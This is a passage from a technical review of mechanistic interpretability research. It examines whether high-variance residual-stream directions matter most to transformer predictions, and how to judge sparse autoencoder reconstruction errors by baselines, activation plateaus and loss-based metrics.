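| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 | 1.13 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 | 0 |

In the third row, removing 512 directions that hold about 0.1% of the variance triples perplexity. A reconstruction with the same errors would still explain almost all of the variance.

The first row is less surprising given how concentrated the variance is. After block 3, two dimensions hold 90% of it, presumably because of massive activations, and the other 766 hold the remaining 10%. If the later blocks are roughly similar, keeping eight dimensions discards half of the variance outside the top two, keeping 64 discards a tenth of it, and keeping 256 discards a hundredth. The third row is still striking when the top two dimensions are set aside.

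The table also fits poorly with Salfati's finding that all of GPT-2's principal components are about equally sensitive. If they were, and the errors were small, the loss would rise in proportion to the variance discarded. But discarding the lowest-variance directions, which hold 0.1% of the variance, raises the loss by 1.13 nats, and discarding the next 0.9% adds only 1.28. Per unit of variance, the first group raises the loss about eight times as much as the second. The first group may be more sensitive, or the loss may rise more slowly once the predictions are already bad, but we can't tell which from the table.

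The experiment also doesn't control for how many dimensions remain. A random set of 256 directions would keep only about a third of the variance on average and might do much worse than the top 256 components. The experiment therefore shows that keeping 99.9% of the variance doesn't preserve the predictions, but not that variance is a bad way to choose which 256 directions to keep.

Salfati evaluated perplexity on only 16 held-out samples, all from the WikiText-2 dataset. The differences in perplexity are too large for sampling noise to explain, but the exact figures may not hold for other text or other models.

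### Are predictive directions unrelated to high-variance ones?

Salfati also makes the stronger claim that high-variance directions are "almost completely uncorrelated" with the directions that predict the model's output. The evidence comes from applying canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to the outputs of block 15 and the last block, block 31, in Mistral 7B. CCA finds one direction in each of two sets of activations so that the components along them correlate as strongly as possible, then finds the next best pair, and so on. The top 128 CCA directions and the top 128 principal components overlapped by only 4%.

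That is close to what chance would give. The usual measure of overlap between two $k$-dimensional subspaces, with perpendicular unit vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$ as their axes, is

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i,j} (u_i \cdot v_j)^2.$$

For random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space, this measure averages $k/d$, which here is $128/4096$, or 3.1%. Random subspaces of this size rarely differ from that figure by more than 0.1 percentage points. If Salfati used this measure, the observed overlap is slightly above chance, so it gives no reason to think that the model separates predictive information from the high-variance directions.

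Two subspaces can also overlap only slightly and still carry much of the same information. For example, if a direction has 4% of its squared length along a component of variance 100 and 96% along a component of variance 1, the first contributes 4 units of variance and the second 0.96, so about four fifths of the variation along that direction comes from the high-variance component. Something like this may be happening in Mistral. Salfati reports that CCA directions predicted the last block's activations with an $R^2$ (the share of variance predicted) 23% higher than the same number of principal components did. If that is a relative difference, the principal components achieved 81% of the CCA directions' $R^2$, which is hard to reconcile with "almost completely uncorrelated".

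The CCA directions have problems too. CCA rescales the activations so that every direction has about the same variance, so a direction can rank highly even if it barely varied before rescaling. The calibration set had 8,192 tokens, only twice the number of dimensions. With so little data, CCA can find nearly perfect correlations between two sets of unrelated random numbers. Salfati's regularisation should reduce this problem, but some of the 128 directions may still be mostly noise, and noisy directions would overlap with the principal components at the chance rate. Finally, the directions predict later activations, but the model may not use them to choose the next token.

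### Deleting the top components

Wang ran delete-only tests on six models to compare high-variance directions with those found by reader-writer PCA. For a unit direction $v$, this method adds up the shares of squared weight along $v$ in every matrix $X$ that the heads use to read or write, and in the embedding and unembedding matrices:

$$\sum_X \frac{\|X^\top v\|^2}{\|X\|^2} = v^\top S v, \qquad S = \sum_X \frac{XX^\top}{\|X\|^2}.$$

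Dividing by $\|X\|^2$ gives each matrix equal weight regardless of its norm. The directions with the largest totals are the top eigenvectors of $S$, and Wang took the first ten as candidates.

The next step targets the copying that induction heads do. Because these heads have to move from an earlier token to the one after it, Wang reasoned that copying depends on information about position. Wang therefore chose, from the ten candidates, the two directions with the most positional weight relative to their weight in the token embeddings. In GPT-2, positional weight can be read directly from the matrix of positional embeddings. The Pythia models have no such matrix, so Wang ran them on random tokens and averaged the activations at each position. For Pythia, the choice thus depends on activations as well as the model's weights. In Pythia-160M, deleting the two directions chosen by position removed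 95.8% of copying, while deleting the two with the largest totals, without regard to position, removed 46%.

To measure copying, Wang gave each model 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The benefit of copying is the average loss on the first block minus that on the second, which in GPT-2 Small is 12.61 − 0.21 = 12.40 nats. Wang then set the chosen pair of components to zero at the input of every layer and before the unembedding. The table gives the share of the copying benefit that disappeared, followed by the rise in loss on ordinary text in nats. The top two components come from a middle layer, and the outlier coordinates are the two with the largest typical activations.

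| Model | Reader-writer pair | Top two PCs | Two outlier coordinates | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 92%, +1.6 | 87%, +7.0 | 58%, +4.2 | 0%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 83%, +3.4 | 89%, +7.7 | 71%, +5.1 | 1%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | 82%, +1.3 | 87%, +3.4 | −19%, +1.8 | 0%, +0.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 96%, +8.1 | 42%, +3.8 | 35%, +2.4 | 3%, +0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 86%, +9.7 | 78%, +7.2 | 84%, +6.9 | 0%, +0.0 |
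| Pythia-6.9B | 90%, +8.6 | 85%, +8.2 | 37%, +8.4 | 0%, +0.0 |

Deleting the two directions with the most variance raised the loss on ordinary text by 3.4 to 8.2 nats. Guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so toward the upper end of that range the deletion destroys most of what the model can do. The top components are therefore not an expendable artefact, though the slogan that variance is not importance might lead someone to treat them as one.

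The reader-writer pairs are mostly different directions from the top two components. In GPT-2 Small, the closest match between the plane spanned by the pair and the plane spanned by the components has a cosine of 0.29. The planes are most similar in Pythia-6.9B, where the closest match has a cosine of 0.83, but the remaining directions have a cosine of only 0.26. So ranking directions by variance misses some that matter a lot for copying, and so does ranking them by variance with position. Removing the two directions along which the positional information varies most reduced copying by only 2 to 32% in four of the six models.

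In the GPT-2 models, the reader-writer deletion was fairly selective. It damaged copying about as much as deleting the top two components did, but damaged ordinary text much less. Deleting the top components also raised the loss on the first random block by 3.1 to 7.3 nats, so part of its effect on copying was general damage. In the Pythia models, however, the reader-writer deletion raised the loss on ordinary text by more than 8 nats, more than deleting the top components did, so the reader-writer pairs in those models are probably not specific to copying.

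Random pairs control for the number of deleted directions but not for how far the deletion moves the activations. A random pair in GPT-2 Small holds about 0.26% of the variance on average, while the top two components hold around 90%, if Salfati's figure for block 3 applies. The top pair then has about 345 times the variance but did only about 70 times the damage to ordinary text, so the random pair did more damage per unit of variance. The comparison is rough, because the 0.1 is rounded and a loss close to that of random guessing has little room to rise. Wang also set the components to zero instead of their averages, which would remove an attention sink even if its value never changed. This probably accounts for much of the damage, since the top two components nearly coincide with the outlier coordinates in five of the six models.

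### A near-copy of the top components

Deng, Jin and colleagues found in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* (ICML 2026) that two almost identical sets of directions can have very different effects when removed. They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, adding a 24-dimensional linear path alongside the sparse features. This path is dense, meaning that all its dimensions can be active at every token, and it absorbed a component that closely matches the top principal components and outlier coordinates. Removing this component multiplied the model's loss by 7.5, while removing the top 24 principal components multiplied it by 2.8.

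Deng and colleagues conclude that the learned component is causally necessary. Both results support the view that the high-variance directions are vital to this model, but the gap between the results is harder to interpret. With Gemma's large vocabulary, uniform guessing gives a loss of about 12.5 nats. If the original loss was above 1.7 nats, as one would expect on ordinary text, multiplying it by 7.5 makes the model worse than guessing. A well-calibrated model that merely lacked information would do no worse than guessing. A model that does worse is confidently wrong, which suggests that the edit pushed its activations somewhere unusual.

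This could happen even if the two subspaces were identical. Removing principal components is an orthogonal projection, so nothing remains along them. A learned linear path can read from one set of directions and write to another, so subtracting its output may remove too little or too much. The 7.5 figure therefore may not measure how much more important the learned directions are.

Deng and colleagues also removed the 787 sparse features most closely aligned with the component, which multiplied the loss by only 2.9. They take this to mean that ordinary sparse dictionaries encode the component redundantly. In a separate test, removing the dense component reduced the accuracy of classifying exam questions by topic from 98.7% to chance, while removing 2,048 topic-related sparse features barely changed it. The component therefore seems to carry information about a text's content as well as marking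 special tokens.

### Disturbing the low-variance remainder

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) tested whether the directions outside the high-variance ones matter only a little. The test used larger models and was part of a study of eighteen models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. It starts from the "prediction direction", the unembedding vector of the token to which the model currently assigns the highest probability. Moving an activation along this direction changes that token's logit most directly.

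In ten instruction-tuned models, the angle between the prediction direction and the leading principal components, averaged over the layers, was 83.8 degrees on one set of prompts and 86.7 and 85.8 degrees on two others. Guda interprets this as a sign that models keep most of their variation away from the readout, but random directions in high dimensions are also nearly perpendicular. In a stream with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 89 degrees from a fixed axis, 87 degrees from the space spanned by 12 axes, and 84 degrees from the space spanned by 48. Unless the comparison used dozens of components, the prediction direction is closer to them than a random direction would be. At the last layer, the angle on the first set of prompts falls to about 73 degrees, which is typical for a random direction and a space spanned by about 350 axes. The high-variance directions are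 therefore somewhat related to the current prediction, especially near the output.

For the interventions, Guda split each activation into four perpendicular parts. The first is its component along the prediction direction. The second covers up to 12 directions along which the remainder varies most between prompts, and the third covers up to 16 directions with the next most variance. The fourth, the complement, is everything else, which spans thousands of dimensions with little variance in each.

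Guda scrambled the complement at an early layer by shuffling its coordinates and randomly flipping their signs, which preserves its length. This changed the next-token prediction by an average KL divergence of 2.8 nats. Fully randomising the direction of the high-variance second part changed it by only 0.05 nats, partly because later layers repaired most of the damage. When the models wrote whole responses to a diverse set of prompts, scrambling the complement left only 6.1% of the responses unchanged, though most of the others were still coherent. Three quarters of all responses were slightly reframed versions of the original, and only 2.5% broke down.

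Another experiment did stop the models from generating coherent text. At every step, Guda replaced the complement at a later layer with the one from the previous token. In all ten models, every response diverged from the original by its second token. This shows that the models need the low-variance directions, but it is not very surprising, because the complement spans almost the whole stream and probably holds most of the model's information about the current token.

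These results are hard to compare with the others because the complement is so large. Thousands of weak directions can have a large joint effect even if each one has little effect alone. The complement also includes much of the average activation, which is the same for every prompt and so contributes nothing to the variance. Scrambling the complement disturbs this average, whereas fixing components at their averages would preserve it.

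Halving the complement instead of scrambling it had a much smaller effect, with a KL divergence of 0.047 nats, and Guda concludes that the complement's direction matters more than its length. Part of the difference comes from the size of the edits. A scrambled vector is nearly perpendicular to the original, so the squared distance between them is about twice the original's squared length, compared with a quarter for a halved vector. Scrambling is therefore about eight times as large an edit in squared distance, and it produced 60 times the KL divergence. Adjusting for edit size reduces that ratio to about 7 or 8, which still supports Guda's conclusion.

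In a third experiment, variance was a useful guide to which directions matter. Guda applied a fixed random rotation within one group of directions at every step, about 70% of the way through the network. The table gives the results for open-ended prompts. The third group is the highest-variance part of the complement.

| Directions rotated | Average number of tokens before the response changed | Responses that changed at the first token | Responses that became a different kind of answer |
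|---|---|---|---|
| Top 12 by variance | 1.2 | 64% | 42% |
| Next 16 | 5.6 | 28% | 9% |
| Next 33 to 51 | 6.5 | 23% | 7% |

Rotating the 12 directions with the most variance had the fastest and most disruptive effect, although the third group had about four times as many dimensions. Rotating 12 random directions produced a different kind of answer in only 1.5% of cases. Like deletion, rotation moves activations further along high-variance directions, so these figures reflect both variance and sensitivity. They also show that importance can follow the order of variance, at least among the leading directions and when later layers have less opportunity to compensate.

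### Why high-variance directions may persist

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, report a pattern that could help explain this. They studied directions for concepts such as honesty in Qwen3-8B. They pushed the input of each block's MLP along a direction by a tenth of the input's typical length, and measured how far the MLP's output moved along the same direction. The "gain" is the output's movement divided by the size of the push. A gain of −0.3 means the MLP cancels 30% of the push when the model adds the MLP's output back to the residual stream.

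They compared about 1,000 directions per block, including principal components, concept directions and random directions. Gain rose with variance in every block they report between 6 and 30. The rank correlation was 0.59 at block 18 and between 0.79 and 0.88 at the others. At block 10, the gain was about −0.08 for the leading principal components, −0.19 for a typical concept direction and −0.34 for a typical random direction. In the middle blocks, a concept direction's gain was within 0.004 of that of a principal component with similar variance, so the MLPs seem to respond to concept directions as they do to other directions with similar variance.

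Small differences in gain can accumulate across blocks. If five blocks in a row had the gains measured at block 10, and nothing else changed the push, 66% of a push along a leading principal component would remain, but only 13% of a push along a random direction. High-variance directions would then carry information further through the network. These directions might also have high variance because earlier MLPs did not shrink them.

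The gain differs from sensitivity, though, because it leaves out whatever the MLP writes along other directions. An MLP could cancel a push along one direction and still pass its information on along others. A push of a tenth of the input's length is also much more unusual along some directions than others. In 4,096 dimensions, it is about six times the typical component along a random direction, while the leading components often vary by that much. The MLPs may therefore be suppressing values that rarely occur in their inputs, and might suppress ordinary low-variance signals less. Scherbakov and colleagues made these measurements on 32 stories and one model, and did not test how the pushes changed its predictions.

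### Variance as a ranking and as a weight

GPT-2 Small is the only model here with results from both tests. Removing its top two components, which hold perhaps 90% of the variance, raised the loss by 7.0 nats, while removing its bottom 512, which hold about 0.1%, raised it by 1.13. These increases are only roughly comparable, because the tests used different texts and Wang deleted directions at every layer while Salfati projected only in blocks 3 to 8. Variance ranks the two groups correctly but exaggerates the difference between them. The top group has about 900 times as much variance, but removing it raised the loss only about six times as much. Weighting errors by variance would therefore understate the bottom group's relative importance, as measured by loss, by a factor of about 150.

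Variance is more useful for choosing which individual directions to examine first. Removing the bottom 512 directions does an average of about 0.002 nats of damage per direction, compared with 3.5 for each of the top two. Someone who tested the low-variance directions one at a time might reasonably dismiss each one, but would be wrong to conclude that the whole group doesn't matter.

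## Do a decomposition's errors do more damage than random errors of the same size?

Deleting a principal component moves activations along a single direction, sometimes very far, while an SAE's errors spread over many directions. One can test whether those directions matter by comparing an SAE's reconstruction with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. Both have the same squared error, so they get the same reconstruction score.

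### Gurnee's comparison

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee made this comparison on GPT-2 Small, using two million tokens in sequences of 128. For each activation $x$ with reconstruction $\hat{x}$, Gurnee drew a random unit vector $u$ uniformly from all directions and replaced $x$ with $x + \|\hat{x} - x\|\,u$. In the residual stream, the reconstructions changed the next-token predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random replacements did, measured by average KL divergence. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

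Gurnee ruled out several simple explanations. SAEs that penalise large coefficients tend to make activations too short, but this shrinkage didn't account for the gap. SAE errors at different positions might also reinforce each other, while random errors are independent, so Gurnee replaced the activation at the 32nd token only. The reconstruction still did more than twice as much damage to the prediction at that token as a random error of the same size. The same was true of the prediction at the next token in every layer except the last.

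The whole distribution of KL divergences was higher for the SAE, so a few extreme tokens weren't responsible either. But when Gurnee compared single reconstructions with 500 random points each, some reconstructions did about as much damage as a typical random point and others did far more. Gurnee called the errors pathological and warned that reducing reconstruction error further might not make SAEs more faithful to the model.

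### Missing features, sensitive directions or an unfair baseline

One explanation is that the SAE leaves some features out entirely. A random error changes every feature a little, while a missing feature removes a specific piece of information from what later layers receive. Gurnee suspected that the sparsity penalty causes this by discouraging the SAE from representing features that are active very often.

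A commenter on Gurnee's post suggested almost the opposite, that SAE errors might do more damage because the SAE had found the directions that the model reads. Later layers may ignore small readings to filter out the interference between features in superposition. A random error of length 1 in GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions typically changes the reading along any given direction by only about 0.04, which may be small enough for those layers to ignore. An error of the same length made up of a few feature directions changes a few readings by much more. Gurnee replied that if this were the full explanation, reconstructions should always do more damage than random points, and some didn't.

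The third explanation is that isotropic noise is an unfair comparison. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and isotropic noise falls mostly along directions in which they vary little. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic raised this concern in April 2024 about a similar experiment. Lindsey zeroed or doubled the coefficients of active features in a small transformer and found that the loss rose more than it did after random changes of the same length. Lindsey considered isotropic noise a weak baseline because SAE features probably concentrate in the directions that matter more anyway.

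### Activation plateaus

In July 2024, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel tested whether GPT-2 Small filters out small errors. They changed an early-layer activation at the last token of ten-token texts and measured the KL divergence between the original and changed outputs. When they rotated a real activation in a random direction, the divergence barely rose until the angle reached about 40 degrees. They called this flat region an activation plateau. Artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution had no plateau.

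Plateaus make the small-error formula for KL divergence less reliable, and they don't guarantee that SAE errors are harmless. If a reconstruction leaves 16% of an activation's squared length unexplained and the error is perpendicular to the reconstruction, as in a least-squares fit, the reconstruction points about 24 degrees away from the original. That is well inside the 40-degree plateau for random directions, but the plateau may be narrower in the direction of the error.

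Heimersheim and Mendel did find narrower plateaus in some directions. The output changed sooner when they moved an activation towards another real activation than when they moved it towards a random vector with the same mean and covariance as real activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) repeated this on 1,000 texts, moving each activation in steps of length 0.5 and recording the step at which the final layer's activations changed fastest. On average, this was step 41 towards real activations and step 52 towards random ones.

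Giglemiani and colleagues also built artificial activations out of SAE features. When they chose features that were active about as often as the real ones, the average moved to step 50. When they also matched the angles between the features, it moved to step 43, almost the same as for real activations. But even these artificial activations had less pronounced plateaus around them than real ones did. An activation made of plausible features therefore doesn't necessarily affect the model the way a real one does. This may also apply to reconstructions, since they are sums of SAE features too.

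The MLPs seem to create the plateaus. In *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge* (2025), researchers moved gradually between the activations for two texts in GPT-2 Large that differed only in their last token. For some pairs, the output stayed near its starting point, switched quickly around the middle and then stayed near its end point. Each successive layer made the switch sharper. Holding the MLPs' outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed had little effect. The MLPs' slopes were largest at the boundary between plateaus. For other pairs, the output changed fairly steadily, with no plateau.

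It is less clear whether plateaus are evidence of superposition. A commenter on Heimersheim and Mendel's post argued that a model without superposition could produce the same results. *Characterizing stable regions* (2024) connects the plateaus to differences in meaning, and reports that the plateaus are much larger than the regions where a network's MLPs compute a single linear function.

### A fairer baseline

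Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in the earlier comparisons. Moving an activation $x$ a fraction $t$ of the way towards a target $x'$ gives

$$x + t(x' - x) = (1-t)\,x + t\,x'.$$

Moving an activation halfway to the target removes half of the original, so it removes existing information as well as adding something new. Isotropic noise, or a step along a feature that isn't active, only adds something. This difference matters because Lindsey had found that removing a feature does much more damage than doubling it, although both edits have the same length.

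They solved this by using the difference between two vectors unrelated to $x$. They either drew both from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations, or took two real activations from other places in the text. Subtracting cancels the mean. If activations are sums of features, the difference between two real ones is also a sum of features, some with negative coefficients. The table compares the average effects at layer 6 for errors of equal length.

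| Direction of the error | Removes part of the original activation | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random vector | No | Lowest |
| Difference of two covariance-matched random vectors | No | Higher |
| Difference of two other real activations | No | Almost the same as the row above |
| Towards a covariance-matched random vector | Yes | Higher still |
| Towards another real activation | Yes | Highest |

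The second and third rows nearly agree, so most of the apparent difference between random and real targets seems to have come from subtracting the original activation. In a note later added to the July post, Heimersheim expressed less confidence in its result about sensitive directions but didn't withdraw the result about plateaus.

Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's experiment. The SAE reconstructions again did far more damage than isotropic errors of the same length, but generally about as much as the new baselines. The match was close at layer 6 for SAEs with different levels of sparsity, and looser at other layers. In a blog post about the experiments, Daniel Lee (2024) reports that the SAE's KL divergence was sometimes above and sometimes below that of the covariance-matched baseline, and does not settle why. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of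 Sparse Autoencoders*, write that Gurnee's effect disappears with this kind of baseline, which is a bit too strong because the results varied between layers.

Massive activations could have distorted the covariance-matched baseline. A random vector with the covariance of GPT-2's middle layer typically has more than 90% of its squared length along PC1, while the errors of Delisle and Tan's SAEs lay almost entirely outside it. Lee and Heimersheim don't say whether their covariance included the first tokens, where GPT-2's massive activations occur. The baseline that uses two real activations mostly avoids this problem, because only about 1.6% of random pairs in sequences of 128 tokens include a first token, and the difference between activations at two later tokens has little of its length along PC1. This baseline gave nearly the same result, so the conclusion probably doesn't depend on massive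 activations.

Doing no more damage than a random error with a natural shape is also a fairly weak standard, because an SAE that preferentially preserved what the model uses would do less. At layer 6, these SAEs did about as much damage as the random error.

### What equal lengths reveal about sensitivity

The gap between isotropic and covariance-matched errors is informative even without an SAE. Write $w_i$ for the share of the variance along principal component $i$, $s_i$ for its average sensitivity and $d$ for the number of dimensions. For small errors with mean squared length $\varepsilon^2$, the expected KL divergence is approximately

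$$\text{isotropic: } \varepsilon^2\, \frac{1}{d}\sum_i s_i, \qquad \text{covariance-matched: } \varepsilon^2 \sum_i w_i\, s_i.$$

The first is a plain average of the sensitivities, and the second weights them by variance. The second is larger exactly when variance and sensitivity are positively correlated across directions. Suppose two directions hold 90% and 10% of the variance. If their sensitivities are 0.4 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.25 and the weighted average is 0.37. If the sensitivities are swapped, the weighted average is 0.13. If all directions were equally sensitive, the shape of the errors would make no difference.

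Errors with the shape of real variation did more damage than isotropic ones, so GPT-2 Small seems more sensitive, on average, to directions along which its activations vary more. This conflicts with Salfati's finding that all of GPT-2's principal components are about equally sensitive. Lee and Heimersheim's evidence is stronger on this point, because Salfati's changes in log-probability can cancel when averaged, while KL divergences can't.

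The removal experiments on GPT-2 seemed to show the opposite, since removing low-variance directions did more damage per unit of variance than removing the top two components. But those edits had very different lengths, and comparing errors of equal length avoids that problem. The baseline built from real activations also provides little evidence about PC1, and the model could be less sensitive to changes along PC1 than along other high-variance directions.

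The inference relies on a formula that assumes small errors, and plateaus make larger ones behave differently. Errors with a natural shape concentrate on fewer directions than isotropic ones, so they might leave a plateau sooner even if the slopes at its centre were equal. The results are also averages over many tokens, and Lee and Heimersheim found that the pattern was less clear in individual activations.

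Two papers from 2026 also contradict uniform sensitivity. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* uses the local curvature of the output to divide the stream into directions that should affect a prediction and directions that shouldn't, then applies errors of equal length in each group. It concludes that most of the sensitivity lies in a small part of the space, while a large fraction of directions have almost no effect on the KL divergence. Some difference was to be expected because the groups were chosen by curvature, and the result doesn't show whether the sensitive directions are also the high-variance ones. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* measures the smallest change in angle needed to leave a plateau. It compares SAE features and other candidate features with principal components and random directions, and reports that robustness depends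 on the direction.

A positive correlation between variance and sensitivity is partly good for reconstruction scores, because the directions SAEs have most incentive to reconstruct tend to be ones the model is sensitive to. But it also means that squared error, if judged by the effect of isotropic noise, understates the damage from errors with a natural shape. The understatement isn't quite the same for every SAE, so it can affect rankings. Lee and Heimersheim found that the errors of SAEs with fewer active features did more damage at equal length, so squared error understates how much more a sparser SAE changes the predictions than a denser one does. For SAEs trained on the model's output, the error directions had little effect up to a length of about 50, after which the effect rose steeply.

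### How much of the error is predictable

Unlike random errors, SAE errors can be partly predicted from the activation. Engels and colleagues examined SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 on about 247,000 activations. They fitted a linear function of the activation to predict the squared length of the SAE's error. On activations not used for fitting, it explained between 70% and 95% of the variance, and more than 90% in many cases. The whole error vector was harder to predict. A linear map from the activation explained between 15% and 72% of it, typically about half.

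Large and small SAEs also reconstructed the same tokens poorly. This makes it risky to assume that errors are independent of sensitivity, as in the formula for average KL divergence.

Missing features would make the error predictable. If an SAE ignored a group of directions completely, its error would be the activation's component along those directions with the sign reversed, which is a linear function of the activation. Such an error removes part of the activation, like the edits that Lee and Heimersheim considered unfair baselines. In the example where a least-squares reconstruction leaves 16% of the squared length unexplained, the error has a cosine similarity of −0.4 with the activation. Similarly, Engels and colleagues found that the linearly predictable part of what Gemma's SAEs missed had a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the activation.

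A baseline that removes none of the original activation may therefore do slightly too little damage for a fair comparison with SAE errors, while one that moves directly towards another activation removes too much. Random errors with the same covariance as the SAE's errors and the same average overlap with the original activation would be a closer match. If the SAE's errors still did more damage than these, the cause would have to be something more specific about how they depend on the context.

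Engels and colleagues also tested whether the unpredictable remainder, which they call nonlinear error, affects the model's performance. They added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back to the reconstruction and measured how much of the lost performance this restored. Each part raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size, though the linear part perhaps contributed slightly more than expected. For one of their SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, the two parts were about equally large, so the nonlinear part would account for roughly half of the added loss.

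The nonlinear part is harder to reduce. A second SAE trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part, and learned features that were somewhat harder to interpret. A better method for choosing the coefficients reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. In the middle layers, making the SAE wider at the same sparsity didn't reduce the nonlinear part either. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that a fitted curve leveling off at some amount of error doesn't prove that every method would leave that much.

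Training SAEs on narrower data changes the mix of linear and nonlinear error. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) trained SAEs for Gemma-2-9B only on clinical text. These SAEs had smaller errors than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, and a larger share of their error was nonlinear. This suggests that some of the linear error in general-purpose SAEs consists of features they lacked the capacity to learn.

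### What the errors do inside a circuit

Researchers who use SAEs to trace a computation often keep the reconstruction error as an "error node" at each layer, so that the features and errors together reproduce the model exactly. Even small errors can account for much of the computation. The *Feature Superposition* survey points out that people use the term "dark matter" both for the variance that an SAE leaves unexplained and for the share of a circuit's influence that passes through error nodes. A low value for one doesn't imply a low value for the other.

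In 2025, a group of researchers studied the error nodes in one circuit of Gemma-2-2B. The model had to choose the right verb form after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb should agree with "girls". They scored the model's preference for the correct form on a scale where 1 is the full model's performance and 0 is its performance with every node fixed at its average. Fixing only the residual stream's error nodes at the last token, in all but the final two layers, reduced the score to 0.13. So the model needed information that the SAEs had failed to reconstruct for this task.

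They then left the errors fixed and restored 25 SAE features in each of layers 18 and 19 to their original values, which raised the score to between 0.75 and 0.85. The errors in earlier layers may contain intermediate steps that the model later turns into features an SAE can represent. Or they might contain ordinary features that the SAEs missed, in which case restoring the later features would also repair the damage.

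Fixing any large group of nodes should do some damage, so the researchers also fixed SAE features with similar estimated importance. In the early and middle layers, this did less harm than fixing the errors. They considered the comparison too noisy to show that errors play a special role, and they had no error nodes with known contents to compare against.

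## Does scoring or training on the model's output solve the problem?

Researchers can measure how much an SAE disturbs the model by running the model on the SAE's reconstructions and comparing its predictions with the original ones. They score SAEs this way and also train them to keep the predictions the same. Unlike reconstruction error, neither method weights directions by their variance, but both have other problems.

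### Loss recovered

The simplest output-based score is the rise in loss, $L_{\text{rec}} - L_{\text{orig}}$, but it is hard to know whether a rise of, say, 0.2 nats is large. Many papers therefore compare it with the damage from setting the activations to zero, and report the "loss recovered":

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{rec}}}{L_{\text{abl}} - L_{\text{orig}}}.$$

Suppose the original loss is 2, the loss on the reconstructions is 3 and the loss after zero ablation is 13. The score is $10/11$, or 91%, although a rise from 2 to 3 is a severe loss of ability for a language model. The score is high because zeroing the whole residual stream ruins the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction gives a lower loss. With a milder baseline whose loss is 7, the same reconstruction would score 80%.

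The choice of baseline also makes scores from different parts of a model hard to compare. Lieberum and colleagues found that their residual-stream SAEs raised the loss more than their SAEs for single sublayers, but they note that ablating the stream also raises the loss far more than ablating one sublayer. For example, a residual-stream SAE might raise the loss by 0.1 where ablation would raise it by 11, while an MLP SAE might raise it by 0.02 where ablation would raise it by 0.1. The residual-stream SAE would recover 99% of the loss and the MLP SAE only 80%, even though the residual-stream SAE raises the loss five times as much.

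Other normalisations give different numbers. The research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* uses $2 - L_{\text{rec}}/L_{\text{orig}}$, which is 0.5 in the first example. The log also helps explain mongoobi's reversal, since it covers the same two Pythia models, where the larger model's SAE explained more variance but did worse on loss. With eight active features, the larger model's SAE had 3.7 times the squared error of the smaller model's, but the total variance was 18 times as large, so the share of variance explained was higher. Cosine similarity between the activations and their reconstructions was lower for the larger model (0.81, against 0.86 for the smaller), which agrees with the loss.

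### Loss as an amount of training

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) proposed a more natural measure, the amount of pretraining compute needed to train a model with the same loss. They trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4's residual stream. Replacing the activations with its reconstructions recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation, but the resulting loss was what would be expected from a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

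These two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2 nats, and that zero ablation raises it by 11. A substitution that raises the loss by 0.2 then recovers 98.2% of it but undoes a tenfold increase in compute. One that raises it by 0.4 recovers 96.4% and undoes a hundredfold increase. (These numbers are invented, since the actual losses for GPT-4 are not public.)

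The conversion requires the losses of several models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. OpenAI had these for GPT-4, but outside researchers usually don't have them for the models they study. The conversion also compares only average loss, so a model running on reconstructions may have lost different abilities from those a less-trained model lacks. Gao and colleagues used texts of only 64 tokens, which they say may be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

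All scores based on loss also miss changes in how the model divides probability among the tokens that didn't come next, but KL divergence detects them. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the reconstruction swaps the last two, the loss doesn't change when the first token comes next, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats.

Squared error and output-based scores are nearly interchangeable for some comparisons. When Gao and colleagues fixed the number of active features and varied only the size of the SAE, KL divergence followed a clean power law in squared error. One would expect errors to keep roughly the same pattern over directions in this case. The relationship changed when they compared different designs, with TopK SAEs giving a lower loss than others at the same squared error. It also did not hold when they let a trained SAE use more active features than in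 training, which made the squared error much worse but affected the loss less.

### Training on the predictions

An SAE has a limited number of features, and training it to minimize squared error favors using them for high-variance directions, even if the model makes little use of those directions. *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages* (2024) reports that, in its experiments, most of the features learned with standard training had no causal effect on the model's computation.

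Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, dropped the squared error altogether. During training, they replaced the activations with the SAE's output, ran the rest of the model with its weights frozen, and minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{e2e}} = D_{\mathrm{KL}} + \phi \sum_i |c_i|,$$

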